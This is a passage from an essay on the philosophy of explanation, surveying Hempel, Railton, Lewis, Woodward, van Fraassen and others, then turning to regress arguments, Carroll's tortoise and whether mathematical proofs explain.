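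Hempel may still be right that there is a law behind every true causal claim. That would be a fact about causation, though, and it wouldn't follow that an explanation has to contain the law.

### Improbable events

Adding tacit premises doesn't help Hempel's theory if the full set of premises would make the event improbable. Scriven's example was paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Most people with syphilis never get it, so if all we know is that a man has syphilis, we should predict that he won't. Yet if he does, Scriven thought we can explain it by his syphilis, because nothing else causes paresis.

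Hempel denied that syphilis adequately explains paresis, because so few people with syphilis develop it. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but we wouldn't explain a man's win by saying that he bought one. This is a good reply to the claim that any necessary condition for an event explains it. But a mother who asks why her son has paresis does seem to learn why when a doctor tells her about his syphilis, even though paresis is a rare result.

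In his early work, Salmon replaced Hempel's requirement of high probability with one of relevance. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have untreated syphilis and that ten of them develop paresis. The probability of paresis is one in a thousand across the town and one in ten among those with syphilis. One in ten is far too low to meet Hempel's requirement, but Salmon counts syphilis as explanatory because it makes a large difference to the probability. His explanation is a set of relevant factors and their probabilities, with no conclusion that they have to support. A falling barometer also raises the probability of a storm, but Salmon could exclude it because it makes no further difference once we take atmospheric pressure into account.

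Richard Jeffrey, who also criticised Hempel on this point, held that when a process is random, we can understand only the process. On his view, we explain the outcome by saying that the process is random and follows a certain probabilistic law, and we would give the same explanation if the outcome had been different. Jeffrey made an exception for what he called beautiful cases, in which the outcome is so probable that we could treat it as certain in making any decision. He accepted that an argument could explain the outcome in those cases.

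Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, agrees with Jeffrey about most of this but rejects the exception. If a truly random wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black one, Hempel's theory lets us explain why it stopped on red, but not why it stopped on black. The theory also can't explain why the wheel stopped at a *particular* red stop, since the probability of that is only 1 in 100, even though it must stop at one of them to land on red. A gambler can reasonably ignore a tiny chance, but improbable things do happen, and Railton sees no reason why they should need a different kind of explanation.

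### A uranium atom

Railton's own example is a very improbable event, in which a nucleus of uranium-238 emits an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons). Such nuclei last for 6.5 billion years on average, so the probability that a given one decays in the next year is about 1 in 6.5 billion, regardless of its age.

His explanation starts with quantum mechanics. The alpha particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the barrier that keeps it in the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high, so classical physics implies that it can never get out. But solving Schrödinger's equation for the particle gives a very small probability of finding it outside the barrier. From this, with some simplifying assumptions about the nucleus, physicists derive a decay constant *λ*, and the rest goes as follows.

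1. Every uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − exp(−*λt*) of emitting an alpha particle in any interval of length *t*, unless outside radiation disturbs it.
2. This was a uranium-238 nucleus, and no outside radiation disturbed it.
3. So it had a probability of 1 − exp(−*λt*) of emitting an alpha particle in this interval.

(And it did.)

Railton calls the words in brackets a parenthetic addendum. They are not a fourth line of the derivation, because the lines above them don't entail that the nucleus decayed. He concludes that explanations are in general "accounts, not arguments", although for deterministic events the account happens to be an argument.

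So Railton keeps the derivation but gives up the grounds for believing that the event occurred, which Hempel's theory had joined to it. Anyone who knew only the premises would have an excellent reason to think that the nucleus did *not* decay.

Railton also avoids Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, which made an explanation depend on what scientists know at the time. Suppose scientists discovered two types of uranium-238 nucleus with different chances of decaying. Hempel would say that the old explanation had been acceptable until then, but Railton would say that it had always been false, because its first line gives every nucleus the same chance. Similarly, if the strain of John Jones's infection determined whether he recovered, no probability explains his recovery, however useful the statistics on penicillin are to doctors. Railton accepts that few of the familiar examples of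 statistical explanation may meet his standard, since coins and the weather may not be truly random. His account also depends on individual events having objective chances, and he admits that nobody has made this idea very clear.

Railton explains why the nucleus had a certain chance of decaying, and his addendum only reports that it did decay. He argues that this leaves nothing else to explain. We can't show why the nucleus *had* to decay, because it didn't have to. The addendum also lets us go on to explain later effects, such as a mark that the alpha particle left on a nearby photographic plate, which we couldn't explain from the tiny chance of decay alone.

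Lewis gives a further reason to side with Railton by distinguishing two questions. We can answer "Why did the nucleus decay?" by describing what led up to the decay. To answer "Why did it decay rather than stay intact?", we would have to say how the actual history differs from the one that would have led to the other outcome. If the decay was truly random, the histories don't differ, so this question has no answer. The objection seems to depend on the second question, which no theory of explanation could answer.

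### Anything about the causes

Lewis thinks that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. We can do this by naming a cause or tracing a chain of causes, but also without mentioning any particular cause. For instance, an engineer might say that a bridge's collapse was due to resonance without knowing which events were involved. Lewis takes "we have lungs because they keep us alive" to mean that lungs came from whatever process produces life-sustaining organs, which a creationist and an evolutionary biologist could both accept.

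The information an explanation gives can even be negative. Suppose a CIA man was in the room when a head of state dropped dead, and you ask why he was there. "Just coincidence" may be a good answer, although it tells you only that the causal history doesn't include a plot.

Lewis applies this to an old joke about bad explanations, in which a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. Lewis agrees that this isn't very informative, but he thinks it rules out some other explanations. For example, the opium merchants might have known that opium was inert and followed their customers around, secretly giving them a real sleeping drug whenever they took opium. If the doctor is right, the opium itself had something to do with the sleep.

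This example tests whether steps are necessary. The doctor may have no longer story to tell, in which case his remark about the ink isn't short for one, as a defender of steps might claim. But he has still ruled one out. Lewis thinks that we can have more or less of an explanation, and that looking for the smallest complete unit has distorted the subject. A deductive-nomological argument gives a complete set of causes that are jointly sufficient for the event, but it may leave out earlier causes and how these ones led to the event, which you might also want to know.

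This tolerance makes it hard to say what *wouldn't* count. In one of Lewis's examples, which he owes to Railton, a collapsing star stops because any further collapse would put it in a state that the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of quantum mechanics, does not allow. On this description, nothing pushes back against the collapse, so this looks like an explanation without a cause. Lewis replies that we have still learned something about the causal history of the stopping, which is that it had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself. Negative information is still information, he says, as when you ask about arctic penguins and learn that there aren't any. But if learning that there was no further cause counts as causal information, nearly any explanation of an event will fit the theory, and it's hard to see how an example could count against it.

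### What if things had been different?

James Woodward's theory sets a stricter requirement for causal information. He and Christopher Hitchcock summarize it as the view that explaining something means providing the resources to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" (quoted in Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*). The relevant differences are those that an intervention would make.

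An intervention changes one variable from outside the system and leaves everything else as it was, apart from the effects of that change. Woodward defines an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* more fully. It must set the value of *X* regardless of what normally causes *X*, and if it affects *Y*, it must do so only through *X*. It must also be unconnected to any causes of *Y* that don't act through *X*. For example, holding a barometer's needle down with your finger is an intervention on the needle with respect to a storm. Lowering the atmospheric pressure would also lower the needle, but it wouldn't count as such an intervention, because it might affect the weather directly. Holding the needle down doesn't cause a storm, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

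We can also represent interventions with equations. Harding and colleagues have an example in which Alice comes back from a work trip to Rome with a tan. She gets a tan if she goes to a tanning salon, or if she goes to Rome and it is sunny there:

tan = salon or (Rome and sun)

Here 1 means yes and 0 means no. Rome = 1, sun = 1 and salon = 0, so tan = 1. To intervene on Rome, we ignore whatever caused her to go, set Rome to 0, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Then tan = 0 or (0 and 1) = 0, so she wouldn't have had a tan if she hadn't gone. If we intervene on the tan instead, say by painting her skin brown, we don't change whether she went to Rome. The trip therefore explains the tan, and not the other way round.

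The case is harder if she also went to the salon, because setting Rome to 0 then makes no difference to whether she is tanned, although we may still want to say that Rome was a cause of her tan. The usual solution is to hold salon at 0 and ask whether changing Rome would then make a difference. Philosophers disagree about which variables we may hold fixed.

Woodward's theory makes good sense of the spilled ink. The cave-man knows that the carpet would have been clean if he had kept his knee still, even though he doesn't know any laws of mechanics. He and his listener can both understand this, unlike a tacit law. He can know it without deriving it or knowing about any events between the knock and the stain.

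Railton gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. He considers explaining bad weather by falling atmospheric pressure, and imagines that we could control the pressure in a laboratory simulator. We could then predict the weather there and change it at will, but we still wouldn't know *why* low pressure makes the weather worse. He concludes that explanation has a theoretical aim as well as a practical one. Woodward could reply that somebody who knows how the pressure affects the weather can answer more questions, such as what would happen if the air were very dry. That seems right, but it implies that knowing how to control something and knowing how it works differ only in degree, and Railton thought the difference was more than that.

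Woodward's account is also circular, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause. He accepts this because he isn't trying to define causation in non-causal terms. The circularity is a problem only for those who want a theory of explanation to do that.

### Parts and what they do

Some philosophers, often called the new mechanists, think that to explain something is to describe the mechanism responsible for it. In the best-known account of mechanisms, published in 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as a set of parts that do things and are organised so that together they regularly produce some result.

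A toilet cistern is a simple example. It always refills to the same level because the rising water lifts a float, which moves an arm that closes a valve. The organisation matters as much as the parts. If somebody fitted the same parts with the arm the wrong way round, so that the rising float opened the valve, the cistern would overflow.

The steps in this explanation form a loop rather than a simple chain, because the water level affects the valve and the valve affects the water level. The float's movement is part of the refilling, not an earlier event that sets it off. None of the steps justifies the next, and the mechanists don't ask for an argument that the cistern will refill, although someone who understood the mechanism could probably construct one.

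Demanding a mechanism in every explanation would be too strict. Bas van Fraassen, in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* (1980), recalls that Newton explained the tides and the motions of the planets by gravity, but wrote that he hadn't been able to discover its cause and declined to guess. If an explanation needed a mechanism at every level, Newton wouldn't have explained the tides. Mechanists can reply that he described a mechanism at one level, that of the moon, the earth and the sea, and that every explanation has to stop somewhere.

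They have more difficulty saying what to leave out. The cistern's colour and the maker's name on the float are facts about the parts, but neither helps explain the refilling. Craver proposes intervening on a part to see whether the behaviour of the whole changes. This is sensible, but the idea is largely Woodward's, so describing parts and activities doesn't seem to settle on its own what explains what.

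### Rather than what?

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean at least three things: why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it; why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit; or why he ate it rather than giving it back. "Because he was hungry" answers the third question but not the second. Van Fraassen credits the point to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson and makes it the basis of a theory in which an explanation is an answer to a why-question.

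He identifies a why-question by three things:

- the *topic*, which is the fact that the question is about, such as that Adam ate the apple;
- the *contrast class*, which is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, such as that Adam ate the apple, that he ate a pear, and so on;
- the *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of reason the questioner wants.

Someone who answers "because *A*" claims that the topic is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, that *A* is true, and that *A* is relevant in the required sense. *A* need not entail the topic or make it probable.

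Whether syphilis explains the son's paresis depends on the contrast class. If the mother is comparing him with his brothers, who never had syphilis, then syphilis is a good answer. But if everybody at his country club had untreated syphilis and only he developed paresis, syphilis doesn't explain why he did and the other members didn't, and there may be no explanation. The same distinction seems to work for Hempel's sweepstakes. The ticket doesn't explain why this man won and other ticket-holders lost, but it might explain why he won and his brother, who never bought a ticket, didn't.

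The relevance relation is meant to handle the flagpole case. Van Fraassen thinks that if our interests decide which way an explanation runs, a change of interests should sometimes reverse it, and he wrote a short story to show this happening. A visitor to a French country house complains about the long shadow that a tower casts over the terrace. His host explains the shadow's length by the tower's height, and says he built it that high to commemorate Marie Antoinette. Later a housemaid tells the visitor that the tower marks the place where the host killed a woman he loved, and that he made it tall enough for its shadow to reach the terrace, where he had first declared his love. In her account, the shadow seems to explain the tower's height.

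The story doesn't really reverse the explanation. The host's *wish* for a long shadow came before the tower and caused him to build it that high, while the shadow itself came afterwards. Van Fraassen more or less concedes this when he says that the story switches to a different kind of cause, a person's desires.

Van Fraassen also says very little about relevance. Harding and colleagues repeat Kitcher and Salmon's 1987 complaint that he relies on a notion of relevance without analysing it. If any relation will do, "because somebody hexed it" would be a direct answer to someone who asks why the salt dissolved and is interested only in spells. Van Fraassen allows a question to count a witch's spell as relevant, because he evaluates how good an answer is only at a later stage. Elsewhere he says that a factor can be relevant to an explanation only if it is scientifically relevant. This would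 exclude the spell, but then we need to know what makes a factor scientifically relevant, which is more or less what Hempel and Salmon were trying to find out.

Arguments still have a role in his account of how to evaluate answers. An answer favours the topic most if, together with suitable background knowledge, it entails that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. If it doesn't, it can still do well by making the topic more probable relative to the alternatives. So a condition that Hempel placed on every explanation becomes one of several things that can make an explanation better.

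### What the listener does with it

Harding and colleagues try to describe the role of context more precisely while keeping causation. In their theory, "*E* because *C*" is true when *C* was an actual cause of *E*. Everything else that makes an explanation good or bad comes from the conversation. The listener is unsure about some of the causal facts and has decisions to make. The speaker chooses a true explanation that will help the listener decide well, taking into account the effort of saying and understanding it. The listener may then draw further conclusions from what the speaker chose to say.

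In one of their examples, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob lives nearby, also has a thatched roof, and is wondering whether to replace it. He knows about the burned house's roof and the drought, but not what causes fires. He thinks it equally likely that the fire depended on the thatch alone, on the drought alone, on both together, or on either one. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to him in every case. Keeping it is worth 1 if only the drought matters and −1 otherwise.

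Suppose the fire needed both. Then "because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true, and each rules out one of Bob's four possibilities. In the model, Bob usually chooses the option that looks better to him, and he makes fewer mistakes when the difference is large. With the model's simplest setting, and if Bob takes the speaker's words literally, the probability that he replaces the roof is about 0.62 before he hears anything. It rises to 0.73 if he hears about the thatch and falls to 0.58 if he hears about the drought, so the drought explanation, though true, leaves him slightly worse off than hearing nothing.

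Another example shows that a speaker can convey information by leaving something out. Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he wonders whether Charlie is also upset that Bob forgot his birthday. Alice tells Bob that Charlie is cross because Bob was late. Bob already knew this, but he can infer that the birthday wasn't a cause, since Alice would otherwise have mentioned it. The example counts against a proposal that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had made, that an explanation must cite something the listener doesn't already know. It also shows that inference can matter to an explanation without being part of it, because Bob does the reasoning himself and his conclusion isn't the fact being explained, that Charlie is cross.

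Usefulness may not be the right measure. Telling Bob about the drought may be bad advice about his roof, but it doesn't seem to be a worse explanation of why the other house burned down. The theory also takes its account of actual causes from other work. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nearly any account would do, but it means their theory is mostly about choosing among explanations and relies on other theories to determine which remarks are candidates.

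### The accounts compared

In the table, "no" means that an explanation doesn't need the item, though it may include it. "Grounds for belief" means grounds for believing that the explanandum is true.

| Account | Derivation | Grounds for belief | Causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Yes with exceptionless laws, but only an inductive argument with statistical ones | Yes, though perhaps only potential ones | No |
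| Kitcher | Yes, and it must belong to the set that best unifies our beliefs | Yes, because the derivation provides them | No |
| Strevens | Yes | Yes, because the derivation provides them | Yes, and the derivation must follow it |
| Scriven | No | No | A cause, but not the steps in between |
| Salmon's early account | No | No | No, only factors that change the probability |
| Jeffrey | No | Only when the outcome is almost certain | No, only the random process and its law |
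| Railton | Yes, but for a chance event it ends in a probability | Not for chance events | Usually an account of the mechanism, though some explanations are not causal |
| Lewis | No | No | Information about the causal history, which need not name any cause |
| Woodward | No | No | Causal dependence, but not the steps in between |
| New mechanists | No | No | Causal activities, which may form a loop |
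| Van Fraassen | No, though it can make an answer better | No, though they can make an answer better | Only if the question asks for one |
| Harding and colleagues | No | No | At least one actual cause |

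## Must the reasons in an explanation be explained too?

If you explain the ink on the carpet by saying that your knee hit the table, somebody can ask why your knee hit the table. You might answer that you were reaching for the dictionary. Then they can ask why you wanted the dictionary, and so on. If Lewis is right that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, your first answer already explained the stain. But we might suspect that you only postponed the question, and that an answer explains nothing until somebody has explained it too.

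We can turn this suspicion into an argument:

1. Something can explain only if it has an explanation itself.
2. Nothing explains itself, either directly or by way of a circle of other things.
3. So behind every explanation there is an endless chain of further explanations, in which nothing appears twice.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If *B* explains *A*, then by premise 1 something must explain *B*, and by premise 2 it can't be *A* or *B*, so it must be some third thing, *C*. The same reasoning applies to *C* and to whatever explains *C*, so the chain never ends. If an explanation also has to contain everything it depends on, nobody has ever given one, because nobody has recited an endless chain.

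### The far side of the moon

Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, rejects the first premise. The same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon takes exactly as long to spin once as to orbit the earth. Many people who understand this explanation don't know why the two periods are equal (the earth's gravity slowed the moon's spin until they matched), but they still understand why they never see the far side. In general, we can know that *C* caused *E* without knowing what caused *C*.

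Lipton concludes that understanding isn't like a substance that an explanans must have before it can pass it on. He suspects that some other views of understanding treat it that way. If understanding something meant finding it familiar, perhaps only familiar things could explain. If it meant seeing that the thing had to happen, we might think that only something that had to happen could show that something else had to happen. He counts this against both views.

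The point also applies to explanations that aren't causal. Lipton imagines throwing spinning sticks into the air and freezing them as they fall. More of them are near horizontal than near vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be near horizontal. If all directions are equally likely, about 50 per cent of the sticks will be within 30 degrees of horizontal and only about 13 per cent within 30 degrees of vertical. These geometrical facts don't cause anything. You can see roughly why they hold by turning a pencil in your fingers, even if you couldn't derive the percentages.

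But the moon example refutes premise 1 only if the premise means that we must *know* what explains the explanans. It might instead mean that there must *be* an explanation, whether or not anybody knows it, and the moon's matching periods do have one. To refute this second reading, we need something that explains but has no explanation itself. Railton's uranium nucleus may be an example. If its decay was truly random, nothing explains why it decayed at one moment rather than another, but the time of the decay still explains why the mark on the photographic plate appeared when it did.

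Even if everything had an explanation, an explanation wouldn't have to include the chain of further explanations behind it. The friction of a match can explain a fire without also explaining why somebody struck the match.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. The toilet cistern isn't a counterexample, because the water level at one moment affects the level at a later moment, and neither level explains itself. Philosophers who think a law of nature is only a pattern in what happens face a harder case. On their view, the events make the law true, but the law is also supposed to explain the events. Barry Loewer replies that these are two different kinds of explanation, one metaphysical and one scientific. Marc Lange objects that the two kinds are connected. If gas pressure explains why a balloon expanded, and the movements of molecules make up the pressure, then those movements help explain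 the expansion. By the same principle, the events would help explain themselves, which both sides agree would be a bad result.

### Brute facts

A brute fact is a fact that has no explanation. Leibniz thought there were none. He imagined a geometry book copied from an earlier copy, which was copied from a still earlier one, and so on forever. We could explain each copy by the one before it, but we would still not know why any such books existed or why they were about geometry.

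Some arguments for the existence of God rely on this idea. If neither an endless series nor a circle explains itself, and anything that doesn't explain itself needs something else to explain it, then something must explain itself. A character in Hume's *Dialogues* replies that if you had explained each of twenty particles, it would be unreasonable to then ask what caused all twenty. This seems right for particles with separate causes, but less convincing for the geometry books, since every explanation in the series takes an earlier book for granted.

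According to *Self-Explanation and Empty-Base Explanation*, it is heavily contested whether anything can explain itself, and "it is raining because it is raining" certainly sounds wrong. A fact that explains itself is different from one that doesn't need an explanation, which Shamik Dasgupta calls autonomous. For example, perhaps there is nothing to explain about why bachelors are unmarried. The article also discusses empty-base explanation, the idea that a fact might have an explanation in which no further facts do the explaining, much as logic lets us derive "if it is raining, it is raining" from no premises.

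Other philosophers accept brute facts, which have no explanation. Bertrand Russell said in a 1948 radio debate that the universe is just there. If Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges, is fundamental, no deeper law explains it, but it could still explain other things. Fundamental laws are among the things physicists most want to find, largely because they explain so much.

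Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays helped start the online "rationalist" community, is less willing to let explanations stop. In a story he published in 2007, a member of an ancient tribe asks why water falls from the sky, and a wise man says it is the blood of battling sky spirits. When the tribesman asks where the spirits come from, the wise man can only whisper about the distant past. Yudkowsky compares each new puzzle to a dialog box with three buttons, for ignoring it, explaining it, or worshipping it. Explaining life by chemistry brings up another box about chemistry, and the same happens with atoms, quarks and the Big Bang. He jokes that anyone who hopes for a last explanation that needs no explanation has just pressed "worship". This is a good warning against giving up early. It shows that it is hard to know when we have reached a brute fact, but not that there are none. Chemistry also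 explains a good deal about life even if we haven't yet explained chemistry itself.

### When the last premise is a guess

A similar and much older argument concerns grounds for belief. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century AD (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sextus Empiricus*, 2014), lists five "modes", or ways of getting somebody to suspend judgment. Two raise doubts by pointing out that people disagree and that things appear differently to different observers. The other three deal with whatever someone says to settle the doubts. If she offers a proof, the sceptic asks for a proof of that, and so on without end. If she relies on what she was trying to prove, she is arguing in a circle. If she stops and simply assumes something, the sceptic can just as well assume the opposite.

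Stopping seems much worse for justification than for explanation. Suppose Ann believes that the bridge is closed because Ben told her, and Ben believes it because Carl told him, but Carl was guessing. If we know all this, their agreement gives us no reason to believe that the bridge is closed, however honest Ann and Ben are, because Carl had no grounds to pass on. By contrast, if a flood closed the bridge, then the flood explains why it is closed, even if nobody knows what caused the flood.

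Still, not every belief needs an argument behind it. Carl had neither an argument nor grounds, but a driver who has just seen the barrier across the road has excellent grounds for her belief without having inferred it from others. A sceptic will ask why she trusts her eyes, which is a harder question to answer.

### Aristotle's starting points

Aristotle considers the endless series and the circle in *Posterior Analytics*. He defines a demonstration as a syllogism that gives scientific knowledge to anyone who grasps it. Its premises must be true, better known than the conclusion, and related to it as cause to effect. Freeland, in an outline of the work, translates this last condition as "explanatory of" the conclusion. So a single sequence is supposed to derive the conclusion, give grounds for believing it, and explain it.

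Some of Aristotle's opponents thought that all knowledge had to come from demonstration. They concluded that there was no knowledge, since we can't complete an endless series of demonstrations and can't know premises that nobody has demonstrated. Others thought that everything could be demonstrated, because demonstrations could be circular. Aristotle replies to the second group that a premise can't be both prior and posterior to the same conclusion. He adds that if *A* implies *B* and *B* implies *A*, we learn only that if *A* is true, *A* is true, and anyone can prove anything that way.

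His own answer is that we know some premises without demonstration. To know a conclusion by demonstration, we must know its premises, and since the series of premises has to end, we must know the last ones in some other way. At the end of the book he traces this knowledge to perception, memory and experience. The argument won't persuade a sceptic, because it takes as a premise that we know things by demonstration. But it shows that the sceptic's case depends on the claim that all knowledge comes from proof, which is far from obvious.

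Aristotle wants his starting points to stop the regresses of both proof and explanation, since nothing proves or explains them. But a premise can be unexplained and still be supported, as Newton's law of gravitation was.

### Evidence from the thing explained

Aristotle says that we must be more convinced of the premises of a demonstration than of its conclusion. But in many good explanations, we are surer of the fact being explained than of what explains it. Lipton comes home to find a disembowelled teddy bear and stuffing all over the living room, and infers that Rex has misbehaved again. Rex's misbehaviour explains the mess, though the mess is Lipton's only direct evidence of it.

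This is a self-evidencing explanation in Hempel's sense, like the one in which a star's composition explains the dark lines that reveal it. Lipton gives another astronomical example, in which a galaxy's light is redder than it would otherwise be because the galaxy is moving away. Suppose hydrogen gives off light with a wavelength of 656.3 nanometres, and an astronomer finds this line at 662.9 nanometres in the light of a nearby galaxy. For speeds well below that of light,

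speed ≈ speed of light × (662.9 − 656.3) / 656.3 ≈ 300,000 × 0.01 = 3,000 kilometres per second.

The speed explains the wavelength, even though the wavelength is the astronomer's evidence for the speed and she may have no other way to find it. The explanation is no more circular than that of the star's dark lines.

Aristotle could reply that he distinguishes what is better known *to us* from what is better known *by nature*. The wavelength is better known to us, and the galaxy's motion is better known by nature. The distinction seems sensible, but in drawing it Aristotle concedes that an explanation can start from something we are less sure of.

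Lipton uses these cases to argue against the idea that understanding why something happened means having a good reason to believe that it did. He argues that if the wavelength is our reason for believing in the speed, the speed can't also be our reason for believing in the wavelength. This objection is strong against anyone who thinks explanations must give us reasons we can use, but weaker against Hempel, who allows the grounds to be merely potential.

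Hempel's use of the idea in a medical case is more doubtful. Intense ultraviolet radiation often doesn't lead to skin cancer, so we can't predict from a man's exposure alone that he will develop it. If he does, Hempel suggests, we can infer that he was sensitive to radiation. His exposure and sensitivity, together with the generalisation that sensitive people develop cancer if exposed, then entail that he would develop it. Hempel thought this might also shed light on syphilis and paresis.

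But if "sensitive" only means "would develop cancer if exposed", the generalisation is true by definition and we have learned very little. If chance is partly involved, there may be no such sensitivity to find. Hempel points out that we might one day discover an independent test for this sensitivity. He also admits that a self-evidencing explanation may have poor support. The star is a much better case, because we can infer from well-tested theories that those lines would appear *only* if those elements were there.

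### Achilles and the tortoise

Suppose we accept all of somebody's premises. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows that there is still a way to refuse the conclusion. The tortoise takes a short argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So those two sides are equal to each other.

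The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and asks Achilles to force him to accept it by logic. Achilles asks him to accept another premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes it down. But the tortoise says he can accept all three premises and still not accept Z, so Achilles has to add D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator comes back months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in an introduction to the dialogue that nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime, although philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

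Achilles' first mistake is to treat a rule as a missing premise. The rule he needs is that if you have the statements *P* and "if *P* then *Q*", you may write down *Q*. Adding the rule as another line is not the same as applying it, which the tortoise never does. According to Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the philosopher Peter Winch concluded that learning to infer is learning to *do* something, so no list of further rules can replace it.

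Even a complete derivation doesn't contain everything that justifies it, because the rules it uses are not among its lines. If they had to be, even a derivation with two premises could never be finished.

Gilbert Ryle thought that scientific laws are rules rather than premises, and work like licences to infer one fact from another. On this view, someone who says that an ice cube melted because the water was warm is *using* a law, and hasn't left out a premise. Hempel objects that scientists test laws, and derive them from other laws, as they do with other statements. Many laws also don't take us from one particular fact to another. For example, "Every metal has a melting point" lets us infer from "this key is metal" only that the key melts at *some* temperature. The tortoise's argument doesn't settle this dispute. It shows that some rules must stay outside the list of premises, but these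 can be rules of logic, so Hempel can still include laws among the premises.

### Justification that goes in a loop

We can give reasons for trusting a rule of logic. We could go through the possible cases and show that the rule Achilles needed never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, but we would probably use the same rule to show this. The circularity is even clearer for the rule that the future will resemble the past, since the obvious reason to trust it is that it has worked before.

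In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what to do about this problem, and first shows that probability theory doesn't remove it. Suppose you draw three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If you started out thinking that every proportion of red balls was equally likely, and that drawing balls doesn't change the proportion, the chance that the next ball is red is (3 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 4/11. If you thought the urn began with ten red balls and ten white ones, and you don't put the balls back, the chance is (10 − 3) / (20 − 9) = 7/11. The same evidence leads to different predictions, depending on what you assumed beforehand. Yudkowsky also imagines creatures who expect that whatever has happened often is less likely to happen again, and who justify using this method, which always fails, by saying that it has never worked before.

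He refuses to exempt any assumption from question. We should ask whether our brains are reliable and whether simple theories are likelier to be true, but we can only ask with the brains and methods we already have. He says no argument would persuade a rock, and a listener who couldn't already apply the rule that Achilles needed might not be persuaded by one either. So he accepts that justifications will sometimes lead back to where they started.

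Yudkowsky tries to explain why this doesn't permit arguing in a circle. He imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one saying that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Believing the sheet would not be a reliable way to learn the mass of a helium atom, because nothing connects that mass with what somebody wrote. By contrast, natural selection would have eliminated creatures whose expectations were always wrong, which could explain how our brains became fairly reliable.

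Readers have complained that this doesn't give them a test for telling good loops from bad ones. Yudkowsky partly admits the problem, since he expects people with a bad loop to insist that it is a good one. The creatures who expect the opposite of what has happened before would also dismiss his story about evolution, because it relies on evidence from the past. But the story gives a causal explanation of how our methods could be sound, parts of which we can check, and Yudkowsky uses this explanation as part of a justification.

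## Does a proof explain what it proves?

A mathematical proof is the strictest kind of derivation, and anyone who accepts its premises and follows its steps has excellent grounds for believing its conclusion. A proof in arithmetic also can't run against the order of causes, as the surveyor's derivation of the flagpole's height does, because numbers don't cause anything. So if any sequence of justifications is enough to explain its conclusion, a proof should be.

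Many mathematicians think that some proofs explain their theorems and others only establish them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, Aristotle regarded demonstrations "of the fact" and "of the reasoned fact" as logically rigorous, but only the second kind as explanatory. In the fifth century, the philosopher Proclus complained that one of Euclid's proofs did not explain its theorem. Euclid proves that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees by extending one side past a corner, which creates an exterior angle equal to the sum of the angles at the other two corners. If those are 50 and 60 degrees, the exterior angle is 110 degrees, so the angle beside it must be 70. Proclus objected that the three angles would have the same sum even if nobody had extended the side, so he thought the exterior angle was only a sign of the result, not its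 cause.

Proclus is right that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles without the extra line, but Euclid's proof may still come close to the reason they do. To find the exterior angle, Euclid also draws a parallel to one of the sides, and the result depends on how parallels behave. On a globe, where the straightest possible lines always meet, a triangle can have three right angles.

### Odd numbers and squares

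The first two odd numbers add up to 4, the first three to 9, and the first four to 16. In general, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². D'Alessandro's survey *Explanation in Mathematics* proves this in two ways.

The first proof is by mathematical induction, which has two parts. We check that the theorem holds for *n* = 1, which it does, because 1 = 1². Then we show that if it holds for some number *n*, it also holds for the next one. The odd number after the first *n* is 2*n* + 1, so if the first *n* add up to *n*², the first *n* + 1 add up to

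*n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)².

So the theorem holds for 1, therefore for 2, therefore for 3, and so on.

The second proof is a picture of nested squares. Here each digit stands for a dot:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

There is one 1, and there are three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. To enlarge a square with *n* dots on each side, we add a border made of a row of *n* dots, a column of *n* dots and one dot in the corner, which makes 2*n* + 1 dots. So each new border contains the next odd number of dots, and together the borders fill a square.

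D'Alessandro finds the first proof convincing but thinks that shuffling the symbols gives no clue why odd numbers are related to squares. The picture shows that we get from each square to the next by adding the next odd number.

However, the equation in the inductive proof describes the same step. The 2*n* is the new row and column, and the 1 is the corner. The picture seems to add an interpretation of the symbols rather than a new reason, and a reader who already saw the equation that way might find the inductive proof just as illuminating. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos would accept this, because they hold that a proof explains if it produces understanding in the right way, by helping readers organise many pieces of information into one. So the same proof might explain a theorem to an expert but not to a beginner.

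We also had to know that the answer was *n*² before we could start the induction, but somebody playing with dots might discover it. The philosopher Mark Steiner makes this point about induction in a 1999 mailing-list message, *Sum of the first n positive integers*, and connects it with a general theory of explanatory proofs.

### Bending a right angle

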